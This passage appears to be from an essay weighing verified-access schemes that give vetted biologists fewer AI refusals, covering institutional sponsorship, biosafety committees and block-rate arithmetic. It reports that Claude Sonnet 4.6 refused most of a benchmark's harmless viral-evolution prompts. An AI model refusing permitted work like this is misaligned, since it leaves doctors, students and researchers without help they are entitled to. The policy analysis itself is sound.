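Penalties for misuse are less useful in biology than in cybersecurity, because the model's host may identify the culprit only after the harm has become irreversible. After a cyberattack, a company can often close the security hole and restore its systems from backups, even though it can't take back stolen data, but nobody can recall a virus that spreads between people. Penalties may also fail to deter someone who expects to die or who works for a government.

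An attacker can use a working software exploit within minutes, but a biological design is only text until someone makes and tests it. Feldman and colleagues point out that this usually requires a laboratory, and therefore an institution or a formal collaboration. The delay gives a host time to review suspicious work before anyone can use it.

Biologists already work under more formal oversight than most penetration testers. Many research institutions have biosafety committees that review projects in advance, so a programme can ask for the committee's decision. But these committees mainly review laboratory work, so they may never see a purely computational project. They are also better equipped to judge whether a laboratory can contain a pathogen than whether a colleague is honest.

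### Biologists without an institution to vouch for them

Feldman and colleagues expect verified access to add little friction, because researchers already need approval for laboratory work and grants. They also argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic virus. That is plausible for a genome-design model, but a doctor in a small practice or a student between posts may need a general chatbot's help with a paper on viral evolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most of BioTIER's harmless prompts on that subject.

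Their solution for people without an affiliation is to let an institution sponsor them, which means applying on their behalf and taking responsibility for them. Misuse would damage the sponsor's standing, and the sponsor may gain nothing in return. Banks have responded to similar incentives by closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that were costly to check.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. The sign would be weak if institutions refused most strangers. If they turned down 95% of malicious applicants and 80% of honest ones, a refusal would multiply the odds of bad intent by only about 1.2.

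The criteria would also affect institutions unequally. Company research departments count as institutions in the proposal, but a new start-up has no compliance record and may have no biosafety committee. A university in a poorer country may have excellent virologists but no US federal funding and no existing relationship with the host. OpenAI creates a similar obstacle by requiring a service agreement, and Anthropic started with US organisations.

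Admitting a few large institutions would also lower the profession's overall block rate only slightly. Suppose 5% of virologists' legitimate requests came from approved accounts, and approval lowered the block rate for those accounts from 90% to 10%. By the coverage formula for security programmes, the profession's rate would fall only from 90% to 86%.

Verified access may sometimes leave out the people whose work is most urgent. A hospital laboratory far from any major research centre could be the first to sequence a new virus, and an outbreak that spreads while its staff wait for approval is hard to reverse. Hosts could reduce this risk by letting national public-health institutes vouch for local laboratories before an emergency.
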